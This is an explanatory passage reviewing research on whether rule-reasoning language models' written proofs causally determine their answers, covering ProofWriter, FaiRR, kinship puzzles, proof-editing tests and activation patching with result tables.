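Tafjord and colleagues therefore describe these proofs as post hoc and say they may not reflect steps the model would take. The proofs may still reflect a real deduction, because T5 processes the whole theory and question before it writes its first word. It could work out internally that Charlie is kind, then young, then quiet, write "True", and then write down the same steps. The proof would then accurately describe how the model reached its answer, even though altering the proof couldn't change the answer, which was already written. A model that guessed "True" and then looked for a proof could produce the same output, so the order of the text doesn't show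 which process occurred.

Putting the proof first would make a dependence possible, but the model could still ignore what it had written, because the theory and question remain in view. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives precise definitions of the two extremes. Let e₁ be the prompt, e₂ a written reasoning step, and f̂₂(e₁, e₂) the solution the model writes after both. In perfect *stepwise* reasoning,

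f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f₂(e₂) for every e₁ and e₂,

where f₂ is the correct operation, so the solution follows from the written step whatever the prompt was. In perfect *skip-step* reasoning, the solution depends only on e₁. Both kinds of model can produce flawless text as long as e₂ is the correct step for e₁. They come apart only when someone pairs a prompt with a step that doesn't belong to it.

The answer can also depend on a proof's score but not on its contents. In the RuleTaker experiments of *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, a linear classifier predicts the answer from two proof scores, one for the statement and one for its negation. Replacing a proof with a different one that had the same score would not change the answer.

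### Deriving one fact at a time

Iterative ProofWriter is a T5 model inside a loop. On each pass, the model receives the theory and writes one new fact that follows by a single rule, along with the premises for it:

```
known = the theory
repeat:
    conclusion, premises = model(known)
    if conclusion is "None": stop
    record premises as the one-step proof of conclusion
    add conclusion to known

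if the question is in known:           answer True
else if its negation is in known:      answer False
else:                                  use the default answer
```

When a statement has no proof, the closed-world or open-world assumption determines its default verdict. The lookup is ordinary text matching, and a simple pattern negates a statement by adding or removing "not".

To train the model, Tafjord and colleagues split each theory into single steps. A theory that implies three new facts yields four training examples. In the first, the input is the theory and the target is the first fact. Each later example adds the previous target to the input and has the next fact as its target. In the fourth, the input includes all three facts and the target is "None". The order of the facts is random, except that each fact comes after those its proof needs.

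The dataset page by Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) has a theory small enough to run by hand. Its seven facts include "The cow is big", and it has three rules. By rule3, anything big chases the dog. By rule2, the cow sees the rabbit if it chases the dog. Rule1 applies only to a blue cow, and nothing makes the cow blue, so it plays no part. The loop makes three passes:

| Pass | New fact | Premises cited |
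|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cow chases the dog | rule3, "The cow is big" |
| 2 | The cow sees the rabbit | rule2, "The cow chases the dog" |
| 3 | None | |

For the question "The cow sees the rabbit", the lookup finds the sentence and returns "true". The program builds the proof from the premises recorded on pass 2, replacing the one that is itself a derived fact with the premises recorded on pass 1. For "The cow does not see the rabbit", the lookup finds the negation and returns "false" with the same proof. For "The cow is blue", it finds neither the sentence nor its negation, so the answer is "unknown" in an open world and "false" in a closed one.

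Iterative ProofWriter doesn't give the model the question during the loop. The prompt asks only for "one single-hop inference", and the question is used only in the lookup, after the model has made all its inferences. The model therefore can't generate an answer first and then write steps to fit it.

Tafjord and colleagues claim that these proofs are "faithful" by definition, because the program assembles them from inference steps the model took. This is true of the conclusions. Deleting "The cow sees the rabbit" from the derived facts before the lookup would change the answer. Deleting "The cow chases the dog" after pass 1, and stopping the model from deriving it again, would prevent a model that really takes one step at a time from completing pass 2.

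The cited premises, however, do not affect the answer. Within each step, the model writes the conclusion before the premises, and only the conclusion is added to the theory. If the model had cited rule1 instead of rule3 on pass 1, the theory on pass 2 would be the same, and so would the answer. In this respect, each step is a small version of the all-at-once output.

### The iterative model's own gap

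Although the program looks up every answer among the derived facts, the iterative model's answers score well above its proofs. These are its results on the deepest dataset, after training on theories of depth 3 or less:

| Depth | Closed-world answers | Closed-world proofs | Gap | Open-world answers | Open-world proofs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 95.4 | 4.4 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 1.5 |
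| 2 | 99.5 | 91.7 | 7.8 | 99.7 | 97.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 99.7 | 88.9 | 10.8 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 98.9 | 87.8 | 11.1 | 98.8 | 86.4 | 12.4 |

Tafjord and colleagues say that errors accumulate over the iterations but stay small because single steps are so reliable. This explains why the scores hold up fairly well with depth, but they don't explain why the proofs do worse than the answers.

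Lucky default answers can't be the reason, because the default is wrong for every question in the table. Each question has a proof of either the statement or its negation. Suppose the model fails to derive the fact that decides a closed-world question. If the question is that fact, the default is "false" and the right answer is "true". If the question is the fact's negation, the default is "true" and the right answer is "false". In an open world the default is "unknown", which is also wrong. So whenever the model answered one of these questions correctly, the deciding fact was among its stated or derived facts. On about 11% of closed-world questions at depth 5, the model wrote down the right conclusion, but the proof assembled for it matched no reference proof.

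The most natural explanation is that a single step can reach the right conclusion while citing the wrong premises. Under the output format, this mistake doesn't affect the answer. The gap at depth 1 also supports this explanation, since a depth-1 question needs only one rule application and so has no earlier steps that could go wrong. Some of these proofs may be valid but indirect ones that the references omit, although the references are meant to list every proof.

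More evidence comes from *FaiRR*, which ran the released iterative model on shallower open-world theories and found almost no gap between answer and proof accuracy. At depth 3, the model got 99.7% of answers and 99.1% of proofs right. A model of the same size had scored 98.4% and 95.5% on depth-3 questions from the deepest dataset. Those questions are no deeper, but their theories imply about nine new facts on average instead of about five. With more sentences to choose premises from, the model seems to choose wrongly more often.

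The *FaiRR* experiments also showed that iterative ProofWriter can, within a single step, write a conclusion that has little to do with the premises it cites. Given only "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", the model correctly derived that Chris is quiet. When the researchers added "Steve is blue", it cited the same two sentences but concluded that *Dave* is quiet. No Dave appears in the theory, though the name is common in the training data. Here the premises are usable and the conclusion is wrong, which is the reverse of the error that would explain the gap. Nobody seems to have counted how often right conclusions come with wrong premises, so that part of the explanation remains an inference.

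The simplest form of the explanation also doesn't fit the numbers. If every step had the same independent chance of a bad citation, the closed-world proof accuracy of 95.4% at depth 1 would imply at most 0.954⁵, or 79%, at depth 5, but the actual figure is 87.8%. In the open world, proof accuracy barely changes from depth 1 to depth 4 and then drops by ten points. The bad citations must therefore be concentrated in certain theories or certain kinds of step.

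Negation as failure may be one such kind, since the closed-world gap is about three to four times the open-world gap at depths 1 to 4. For example, to derive that Erin is big in Charlie's theory, the model has to supply the premise "Erin is not kind" itself, which requires a separate search to check that no later step could make her kind. The proof records that search as a single premise, so even a model that writes out every step leaves out some of the deduction.

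At least 91% (11.1/12.2) of the iterative model's wrong closed-world proofs at depth 5 come with a right answer. The corresponding open-world figure for the all-at-once model trained to depth 3 is 90%. These figures are nearly the same, even though the iterative model looks up its answer among facts it has derived and the all-at-once model writes its answer before any proof exists. A gap between answer and proof scores is therefore not enough to show that the answer did not depend on the derivation.

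*FaiRR* draws the stronger conclusion that answers and proofs may not depend on the same reasoning. Its evidence is that the smaller iterative model loses about 11 points of proof accuracy from depth 4 to depth 5, but only one point of answer accuracy. The conclusion can't be right about the iterative model's answers, because the lookup uses only the stated and derived facts. It is a fair worry about the premises, which can be wrong without affecting anything else.

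### Choosing the premises before the conclusion

The FaiRR model is designed to close this loophole. It also derives one fact at a time, but it chooses the premises first and then writes a conclusion from those premises alone. The work is split between three transformers, which the researchers trained separately, and a lookup that involves no learning:

| Component | What it receives | What it outputs |
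|---|---|---|
| Rule selector | The question, all facts so far, all rules | One rule, or a signal to stop |
| Fact selector | The question, the chosen rule, all facts so far | One or more facts |
| Composer | The chosen rule and facts | A new fact |
| Lookup | The question, all facts so far | True, false or unknown |

To derive that Charlie is quiet, the composer would receive the rule "If someone is big and young then they are quiet" and the facts "Charlie is big" and "Charlie is young", but not the question or the rest of the theory. If someone replaced "Charlie" with "Erin" in those facts, a working composer would conclude that Erin is quiet. In this design, the cited premises affect the conclusion, which affects the answer.

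This design makes FaiRR somewhat less accurate. On open-world questions up to depth 3, FaiRR gets 99.2% of answers and 98.8% of proofs right, compared with 99.8% and 99.7% for iterative ProofWriter. At depth 5, which is deeper than its training data, FaiRR falls to 79.2% of answers and 68.1% of proofs, while an iterative ProofWriter of similar size gets 96.5% and 82.3%. The main cause is that the rule selector stops too early, which accounted for 80% of the FaiRR errors that the researchers examined by hand.

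FaiRR still has an 11-point gap at depth 5, even though its conclusions come only from the cited premises. This may be because the fact selector adds facts the rule doesn't need, which the composer ignores, or because it leaves out a fact the rule does need. Given the rule about big and young people and only "Charlie is big", a composer could easily write "Charlie is quiet", and nothing in FaiRR checks that both conditions hold. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025), which studies how models select premises for syllogisms, counts missing premises as true failures, but not unnecessary ones, which still allow a valid proof.

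The researchers considered robustness to be the main benefit of the design. They took the depth-3 theories and replaced the subjects (people and animals), the attributes, or both with words that do not occur in the training data. Both models had trained only on the original vocabulary:

| Words replaced | ProofWriter answers | FaiRR answers | ProofWriter proofs | FaiRR proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
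| Subjects | 89.6 | 96.8 | 88.4 | 95.9 |
| Attributes | 97.8 | 96.7 | 97.4 | 95.6 |
| Both | 94.8 | 95.4 | 93.4 | 94.3 |

With new subjects, ProofWriter's answer accuracy at depth 1 drops to 79.1%, compared with 96.0% for FaiRR. *FaiRR* attributes this to spurious patterns that ProofWriter can exploit because it receives the whole theory at every step, and the invented Dave fits that explanation. But FaiRR's advantage is mostly limited to new subjects. It does slightly worse than ProofWriter with new attributes and is barely ahead when both are new, which is odd if unfamiliar subjects are the problem.

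FaiRR's composer also has trouble with unfamiliar words. From a premise about a racer, it concluded that "the janitor likes the race". Training only the composer on new subjects raised answer accuracy in that test from 96.8% to 98.5%. Restricting a component's input ensures that its output can't draw on anything else, but the output can still be wrong.

The design also leaves open how FaiRR chooses its steps. Because both selectors receive the question, the rule selector could predict the answer by some other means and then pick rules that lead to it. The resulting proof would look the same as one found without predicting the answer first. Iterative ProofWriter avoids this by withholding the question, but it then has to derive everything it can, which makes FaiRR about 3.5 times faster.

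The choice matters most when the answer is "unknown". FaiRR answers "unknown" when the rule selector stops before there is a match for the lookup to find, and it gives no proof for the decision to stop. If a shortcut led the selector to stop, the output would be "unknown" and "None", the same as if it had searched properly and found nothing.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems enforce similar dependences on large general-purpose language models, mostly through prompts and surrounding programs. *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) divides the work among four modules, each a prompted language model. The first picks rules that might apply to a given fact. The second tries to derive a single new fact from that fact and one rule. If the rule has a further condition, the third searches the known facts for the missing premise, and the branch ends if there is none. FaiRR lacks this check, but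 in *LogicTree* a language model carries it out and can get it wrong. The fourth compares each new fact with the question, and the search ends when one confirms or contradicts it.

With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, LogicTree reached 97.0% proof accuracy on ProofWriter questions, compared with 73.5% when the same model reasoned step by step. The smaller GPT-4o-mini reached only 78.8% with LogicTree, so the structure does not make up for weak individual steps. Trained models can also produce very reliable steps. SIP-BART, the model in *Reasoning in Transformers*, writes fully consistent proofs more than 99% of the time.

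Other designs constrain only the format of the proof. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the model writes each step as a record containing its premises, one new conclusion in the formal language Lean, and the inference rule. The premises come before the conclusion, and the last conclusion must be identical to one of the answer options. Because that last conclusion is the answer, a correct proof can't contradict the answer.

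This format cannot enforce faithful step-by-step reasoning, although the paper says it does. The prompt has the model reason freely in a separate block before writing the formal steps. By then the model may already have chosen its answer, and it can write steps that lead to it. A program can check whether the steps are valid, but not whether the model needed them to reach its answer.

The strictest design takes deduction away from the language model. In *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the model may propose only facts and rules that it finds in a source text, and a conventional program derives the answer. The model also may not propose the kinds of fact that a rule can conclude, so if some rule can conclude that a person is quiet, the model may not enter "Charlie is quiet" as a source fact. Li and colleagues prove that such a conclusion can then enter the system only through a rule,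 whatever the model writes.

The proof assumes that no property appears both in the permitted source facts and in the conclusion of a rule. Charlie's theory violates this assumption because "Charlie is big" is a stated fact and rule10 can also conclude that someone is big. The system would therefore have to reject a premise that the proof needs. Allowing stated facts about any property would solve that problem, but then the model could enter "Charlie is quiet" directly, and only a check against the source text would prevent this.

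That check is the weak point. If the model misreads the source, the program will validly derive a wrong answer from the misreading. On a set of questions about contracts, Li and colleagues had a language model recheck the facts behind each answer against the source. With DeepSeek as the model, this removed a quarter of the wrong answers that a comparison of two separate attempts had missed. This design makes clear how the program chose each step, but the proof records the program's deduction and gives no evidence of how a transformer would have answered the question by itself.

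## Tests that check, supply or alter the proof

To tell Model R from Model S, an experimenter has to keep the theory and question fixed, give the model a different proof, and see whether the answer changes. This test isn't useful for PRover or all-at-once ProofWriter, because they don't read a proof before they answer. For ProofWriter, Tafjord and colleagues used a weaker test of whether the model confirms the steps it has written.

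### Direct and mediated effects

A theory can affect a model's answer directly or through its effect on the proof. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) separates these two routes using definitions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two versions of Charlie's theory illustrate these routes.

Let X₀ be the original theory in an open world, with the question "Charlie is quiet". Let X₁ be the same, except that rule18 now says that anyone big and young is *not* quiet. R₀ and R₁ are the correct proofs for the two versions, so R₀ ends in "Charlie is quiet" and R₁ ends in "Charlie is not quiet". If Y(X, R) is the probability that the model answers "true" when it has theory X and proof R in front of it, then

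direct effect = Y(X₁, R₀) − Y(X₀, R₀)

indirect effect = Y(X₀, R₁) − Y(X₀, R₀).

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the theory and keeps the old proof; to measure the indirect (or mediated) effect, they change the proof and keep the old theory. Model R takes its answer from the last line of the proof, so its direct effect is 0 and its indirect effect is −1. These values are swapped for Model S, which does not use the proof. A real model can show both effects to some degree.

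A small indirect effect is hard to interpret because R₁ relies on a rule that X₀ doesn't contain. A model that carefully checked the proof against the theory would reject it and answer "true", as Model S would. An answer that follows the altered proof is therefore good evidence of dependence, but if the answer stays the same, the model may have either ignored the proof or checked it and rejected it.

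### Asking ProofWriter about its own steps

To check a proof from all-at-once ProofWriter, Tafjord and colleagues split it into steps and gave each step to the same model as a new question. For the last step of Charlie's proof, the model would receive only "Charlie is big", "Charlie is young" and rule18, and be asked whether Charlie is quiet. If it answers "true" for every step, it has confirmed the proof. This checks the whole proof in the open world but only part of it in the closed world, because a premise such as "Erin is not kind" can't be checked without the full theory.

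These are the open-world results:

| Trained to depth | Tested at depth | Correct proofs | Correct and confirmed | Share of correct proofs confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 71.4 | 66.1 | 93 |
| 3 | 5 | 35.1 | 16.4 | 47 |
| 5 | 5 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 99 |

The model confirms nearly all of its correct proofs at depths it has trained on, but fewer than half two levels deeper. The closed-world figures are similar, with 27.4% of proofs correct and 13.8% confirmed at depth 5 after training to depth 3.

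The model is almost perfect on one-step questions, yet it rejects steps in some correct proofs. Tafjord and colleagues attribute this to wrong intermediate conclusions that the model wrote in those proofs. For example, the proof string might correctly show rule12 leading to conc2, while the key at the end wrongly gives conc2 as "Charlie is kind" instead of "Charlie is young". The labels match the reference, but the step as written doesn't hold. If this explains most of the rejections, about half of the "correct" depth-5 proofs contain a false intermediate sentence, and the proofs are even worse than the 35.1% figure suggests.

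Tafjord and colleagues describe a confirmed step as one that the model "believes", but the model may not have used that step to reach its answer. In the check, the model answers new questions about a handful of sentences after it has answered the original question. It could confirm every step even if it had reached the original answer by a shortcut. The check can't measure an indirect effect because nothing in it can change that answer.

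The model usually answers correctly without a proof that it can both write and confirm. After training to depth 3, it gets 93.7% of open-world answers right at depth 5, but only 16.4% of questions have a correct and confirmed proof. At least 77% of questions therefore have a right answer without one.

### Kinship puzzles with and without proofs

Gontier and colleagues trained models that write the proof before the answer, so the answer can depend on it. Their puzzles come from CLUTRR, a dataset of short stories about families. In one, Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, Gregorio is Natasha's brother and Florence is Gregorio's sister, and the question is how Florence is related to Betty. The proof combines two facts at a time. Gregorio is the brother of Betty's granddaughter, so he is Betty's grandson. Florence is the sister of Betty's grandson, so she is Betty's granddaughter.

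The rules for combining relationships don't appear in the story. They are the same in every puzzle, and the model has to learn them from the training examples, whereas each RuleTaker theory comes with its own rules. The answer is one of 20 relationships, so a lucky guess is less likely than on a true-or-false question.

A puzzle's level is the number of facts in the story, and a level-*k* puzzle needs *k* − 1 proof steps. Gontier and colleagues trained on 300,000 puzzles from levels 2, 4 and 6, and tested on 10,000 puzzles from each level from 2 to 10. They used small transformers of about 2.5 million parameters, though a version with 145 million did hardly any better. They compared five kinds of training data:

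- *Short forward* proofs contain only the necessary steps and end with the answer.
- *Short backward* proofs contain the same steps in reverse, so the answer comes first and its support follows.
- *Long forward* proofs combine every pair of facts that can be combined until they reach the answer.
- *Long backward* proofs are long forward proofs in reverse.
- The *no-proof* model writes only the word "none" before its answer.

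In the main experiments, Gontier and colleagues replaced the names with a small set of tokens, so that every possible fact about two people appeared in training. Almost all of the complete test proofs were still new. With stories in templated English, every model except the short-forward one could answer puzzles at levels 3 and 5, which were left out of training. All of them got worse beyond level 6. The no-proof model tended to give the best answers.

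The models wrote few valid proofs at any level outside the training data, even at levels 3 and 5. Forward proofs were valid more often than backward proofs, but the models trained on backward proofs usually gave better answers. This is because a backward proof states the answer in its first step, which a model is more likely to get right than the last step. The model can then copy the answer from there, even if the rest of the proof is wrong. A reviewer of Gontier and colleagues' paper also suggested that the first step may be all that matters.

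If so, the answer depends on only one sentence of the written proof. The model has to work out that sentence before writing any of the supporting steps, much as all-at-once ProofWriter has to work out its answer before writing a proof.

### What happens when the model receives the true proof

Gontier and colleagues then gave each model the true proof and had it write only the answer. At levels 2 to 6, every model trained on proofs beat the no-proof model, so the proofs clearly had an effect. At higher levels, accuracy still fell, even though the answer was in the text.

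The appendix gives exact figures for a harder version of the task. It keeps the original first names, so most of the facts in the test stories are new to the model. Here are the answer scores of the no-proof model and the two forward models:

| Level | No proof | Short forward, own proof | Short forward, true proof | Long forward, own proof | Long forward, true proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.7 | 30.1 | 72.1 | 19.5 | 26.5 |
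| 3 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 10.7 | 14.2 | 59.6 | 10.7 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 31.4 | 9.1 | 17.4 |
| 6 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 58.7 | 8.8 | 24.2 |
| 7 | 20.1 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 10.4 | 22.6 |
| 8 | 15.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

The short-forward model's own proofs were valid about a third of the time at level 2 and almost never at other levels. Giving it the true proof raised its accuracy at level 4 from 14.2% to 59.6%, but lowered its accuracy at level 7 from 6.6% to almost zero.

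The drop probably happens because the models fail to copy the answer from the proof. In a forward proof, the answer is in the last step, so its position depends on the length of both the story and the proof. The longest proofs in training had five steps, and at level 7 the answer comes after a sixth. Gontier and colleagues suggest that transformers rely heavily on the answer's position and can't copy it from a position they haven't seen. In a backward proof, the answer's position depends only on the length of the story, which would explain why the models generally found backward proofs easier to use.

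Here the proof had a large effect on the answer, which was wrong because the model interpreted the proof incorrectly. A wrong answer after a correct proof therefore doesn't always mean that the proof had no effect on it.

### Are the proofs decoupled from the answers?

To explain the no-proof model's success, Gontier and colleagues suggest that models may generate proofs "in a decoupled way from the computations yielding the final answer". They also suggest that invalid proofs mislead the models that write them. These explanations conflict, because a bad proof can only mislead a model whose answer depends on it.

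The experiment with true proofs favours the second explanation. If the answers were fully independent of the proofs, supplying a true proof would not raise accuracy by 45 points at level 4 or eliminate it at level 7. The no-proof model's success is weaker evidence, because it is a separate model, trained differently. It shows that a transformer can solve these puzzles without writing a proof, but not that the other models do so.

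The true proof states the answer, so a model could benefit from it by copying one relationship and ignoring every other step. To test whether the derivation matters, an experimenter would have to alter the steps and the conclusion separately, for instance by supplying correct steps with a wrong last line. Gontier and colleagues supplied only true proofs, so their results show that the models' answers depend on the proof's text, possibly only on the sentence that states the answer.

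### Interventions on ProofWriter questions

Bao and colleagues intervened on ProofWriter questions themselves, using general-purpose language models instead of models trained for the task. They took 600 questions from the depth-5 development data, with "true", "false" and "unknown" as the options. In one condition they replaced the model's reasoning with a reference proof. In another they kept the model's own reasoning but turned the last third of its statements into negatives. They also tried adding a hint to the instructions, such as "I think the correct option is B", where B was wrong. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

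| Model | Own reasoning | Reference proof | Own reasoning, last third negated | Reference proof and wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.0 | 77.7 | 42.7 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4 | 70.8 | 99.3 | 62.6 | 93.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.0 | 53.8 | 38.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.5 | 61.7 | 50.0 | 40.9 |
| Mistral 7B (base version) | 51.0 | 85.5 | 34.7 | 13.8 |

Every model did better when given the reference proof, so the written reasoning has an indirect effect on ProofWriter answers. GPT-4 came closest to Model R, answering almost every question correctly with that proof, while GPT-3.5 Turbo still got more than a fifth wrong.

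Given a correct proof and a wrong hint, Llama 2 7B scored 5.8%, far below the 33% expected from guessing, so it must usually have followed the hint. This shows a direct effect of the instructions on the answer. Bao and colleagues never changed the theory while holding the proof fixed, so they didn't measure the direct effect of the theory, which matters most for rule reasoning.

Negating the last third of the reasoning had a smaller effect on accuracy than one might expect if the models just took the answer from the end. This may be partly because changing the reasoning can also make some wrong answers right, which offsets the losses. Weak models also have little accuracy to lose. Two further-trained versions of Mistral 7B scored 37.7% and 31.0% with their own reasoning, and negating the ending changed neither score by more than 0.3 points. Supplying reference proofs raised these scores by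 38 and 24 points, so the models were not ignoring the text.

Bao and colleagues chose to negate statements at the end of the proof because negating them at the beginning or in the middle had no significant effect in their trials. When they swapped names or shuffled the steps, the models typically disregarded the altered reasoning and started a new line of their own. As with the kinship puzzles, the answers seem to depend mainly on the part of the proof that states or nearly states the conclusion.

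### Why editing one step may change nothing

An early step can matter even if editing it doesn't change the answer, because the later steps may already contain everything required to reach that answer. Suppose someone changes "Charlie is kind" to "Charlie is not kind" but leaves "Charlie is young" and "Charlie is quiet" unchanged. A model that reads the proof from the end will still answer "true", even if the original step was necessary for generating the later ones.

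The experimenter can therefore keep the later steps or have the model write them again. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, tried both. They replaced one reasoning step with an irrelevant fact and measured how much less probable the original answer became:

score = log p(answer | question, original steps) − log p(answer | question, altered steps).

A score of *s* means that the original answer is e^*s* times less probable after the change. When Mistral 7B rewrote the later steps, the average score was 1.16 on arithmetic word problems, which makes the original answer about a third as probable. The average was 0.07 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. With the later steps held fixed, the scores were 1.10 on the word problems and 0.03 on StrategyQA. Rule-reasoning questions also have very few possible answers, so they may show similarly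 small effects. But a model can easily skip an irrelevant fact, so a test that uses one may underestimate how much the model relies on its steps.

An edit that contradicts a rule is harder for a model to skip. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes such edits on PrOntoQA, a set of rule-reasoning questions about invented creatures. For example, it changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". But the original rule is still in the theory, so a model that checks the theory again can correct the edit.

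### Edits with a known right answer

An edit is easier to interpret if it implies one definite new answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four tasks with this property, none of them rule reasoning. In one, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight items true or false and then adding up their points. If an experimenter flips an item, simple arithmetic gives the new grade.

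Somov and colleagues measured how often each of 12 models made a final decision that matched its own intermediate work, and how often the decision still matched after that work was edited. On a fact-checking task, decisions matched the original work 72% of the time on average, but matched both before and after the edit only 49% of the time. The gap was largest when models had to trace a short computer program and predict its output. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, gave an output that matched its own trace 74% of the time, but its output matched the edited trace only 17% of the time. The smallest model in the same family scored 26% on both measures.

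The large model can probably work out the output from the program itself, so its answer agrees with its trace without depending on the trace. The same could easily happen in rule reasoning, since RuleTaker answers well without any proof.

The models may have been correct to disregard an edited trace that conflicted with the program. To test this, Somov and colleagues told two of the models that the intermediate work might have been edited and should take priority. The results were inconsistent. With the strongest wording, one model's score for matching both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63% on the grading task, fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking, and stayed at 30% on program traces.

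The gap almost disappeared when the models passed their intermediate work to an external program that computed the decision. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the gap comes from difficulty with the final calculation, although they attribute the failures on program traces to models bypassing the trace. The experiment can't fully separate these causes, because the external program both does the calculation and prevents the model from substituting its own answer. The lookup in iterative ProofWriter has the same two effects.

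Somov and colleagues also found that models more often followed edits that spoiled correct work than edits that repaired faulty work. Bao and colleagues' results on ProofWriter suggest the opposite, with larger gains from reference proofs than losses from negated endings. The edits are too different to compare directly, but an experiment that only repairs or only damages proofs could give a misleading estimate of how much the answer depends on the proof.

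### Replacing the activations of a step

Editing a proof changes the text the model reads. *Activation patching* changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each word at each layer, while leaving the text the same. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares the two methods on the same puzzles.

Each puzzle is a chain of lookups among made-up words. An invented example would be "The guard of Brell is Tavo" and "The rival of Tavo is Munk", with a question about the rival of the guard of Brell. The model writes each intermediate result as a numbered step and then gives the answer. The puzzles have two to six lookups, or *hops*, with 50 puzzles of each length. The experiment works like this:

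1. The model solves the original puzzle, writing "Tavo" as its first step.
2. The experimenters change one fact so that the first step becomes "Selk", run the model again, and save its activations at the word "Selk".
3. They return to the original puzzle, replace the activations at "Tavo" with the saved ones at a single layer, and let the model continue.
4. They count a success only if the final answer becomes the rival of Selk.

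The last condition is strict because tampering with a network's activations can disrupt its answer in many ways, but is unlikely to produce one particular wrong answer unless the model is using the content of that step.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters:

| Intervention | Answer switched to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Edit the text of the step | 88.2% |
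| Replace the activations of the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Replace the activations of the step | 76.9% |
| Replace activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Replace activations after the answer | 0% |

So on this task, the model's answer usually depends on the steps it writes. The effect is strongest in the early and middle layers and disappears by layer 20 of 36.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps. In a matched comparison, 111 interventions worked only as text edits and 14 worked only as activation patches. The gap was largest on the easiest puzzles, at 20.2 points for two hops compared with 6.6 points for six. One possible reason is that a model can reread edited text and adapt to it, even if it would not normally rely on that step.

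Activation patching could also understate the dependence. The main results come from replacing activations at layer 8, which leaves the original word's activations in earlier layers unchanged, so they can still influence later words. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also had to truncate some replacements when the two words had different lengths. The true figure may therefore lie between 76.9% and 88.2%.

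The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less than Qwen3-4B did, especially on long puzzles. Its success rate fell from 68% at two hops to 30% at six, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. Text editing gave the smaller model scores 9 to 19 points higher, which would have hidden part of this weakness. All these figures cover only puzzles that the model originally answered correctly and in the right format (120 of 250 for Qwen3-1.7B and 224 for Qwen3-4B), so the fall is not simply a result of more wrong answers on long puzzles.

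### From lookup to rule reasoning

Lookup puzzles are simpler than rule reasoning in ways that make written steps more useful. Each hop needs the previous result and one fact, so only one path leads to the answer. Rule reasoning can require two conditions at once, a choice among many applicable rules, or a search that fails. A statement may also have several proofs, so a model could lose one step and still correctly reach the same conclusion another way.

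The tasks also differ in how many answers are possible. A lookup puzzle has many, so a disrupted model is unlikely to switch to the predicted one by chance. When the only answers are "true" and "false", any change of answer is a change to the predicted one, so disruption alone could produce it. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) also uses activation patching, but on multi-step arithmetic, which has many possible answers.

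A stricter test for rule reasoning could use open questions, such as which animal the cow chases. The experimenter would need to design each theory so that changing one intermediate fact leads to a different animal, and so that the original answer has no other proof. The experimenter could then change that fact in the proof, have the model write the rest again, and check whether it names the new animal.

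## Experiments that change the proofs in the training data

Researchers can alter the proofs a model learns from, rather than the proof in front of a trained model, and see how its answers change. Such experiments bear on two separate claims, that training on proofs improves a model's answers and that the proof a model writes for a question produces its answer to that question. PRover shows that the first can be true without the second. It seems to answer better because it was trained on proofs, but the proof it outputs has no effect on its answer.

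### Weakening PRover's proof components

Saha and colleagues weakened PRover's proof components in several ways and tested each version on the deepest dataset:

| Version | Answers | Facts and rules | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRover | 99.3 | 89.2 | 87.1 |
| No edge classifier | 99.4 | 88.9 | – |
| Random embedding for negation as failure | 99.5 | 83.1 | 81.7 |
| No constraints on the proof's shape | 99.4 | 90.1 | 81.9 |
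| Constraints at test time only | 99.4 | 90.1 | 82.9 |
| Proof may be in several pieces | 99.3 | 89.2 | 87.0 |
| No proof components (RuleTaker) | 99.2 | – | – |

The "facts and rules" column gives the share of questions for which the model picks exactly the right set of sentences. Weakening the proof components lowers proof accuracy by up to 5.4 points but never lowers answer accuracy, which is expected because the answer classifier doesn't receive the proof. The table is a poor test of whether proof training helps the answers, though, because RuleTaker gets 99.2% of them right without any proofs, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

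There is more room when the test questions are deeper than the training questions. Here both models answer the same test questions, up to depth 5, after training on shallower ones:

| Deepest training questions | RuleTaker answers | PRover answers | PRover proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5 | 68.7 | 44.4 |
| 1 | 63.5 | 73.7 | 63.8 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 89.6 | 72.6 |
| 3 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 79.1 |

PRover's advantage over RuleTaker is 15 points after depth-0 training and is gone by depth-3 training. About 6,300 of the 20,192 test questions have depth 0. If PRover answers all of those correctly, it gets about 55% of the deeper ones right, compared with 32% for RuleTaker and 50% for guessing. RuleTaker scores below chance because it has learned to call every fact false unless the theory states it, and proof training may have produced the 15-point gain mostly by weakening that bias. The models trained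 to depth 2 give better evidence that proof training helps with reasoning. On questions of depth 3 to 5, PRover gets roughly 68% right by the same calculation and RuleTaker 52%, so PRover does seem to have learned something useful about chaining rules.

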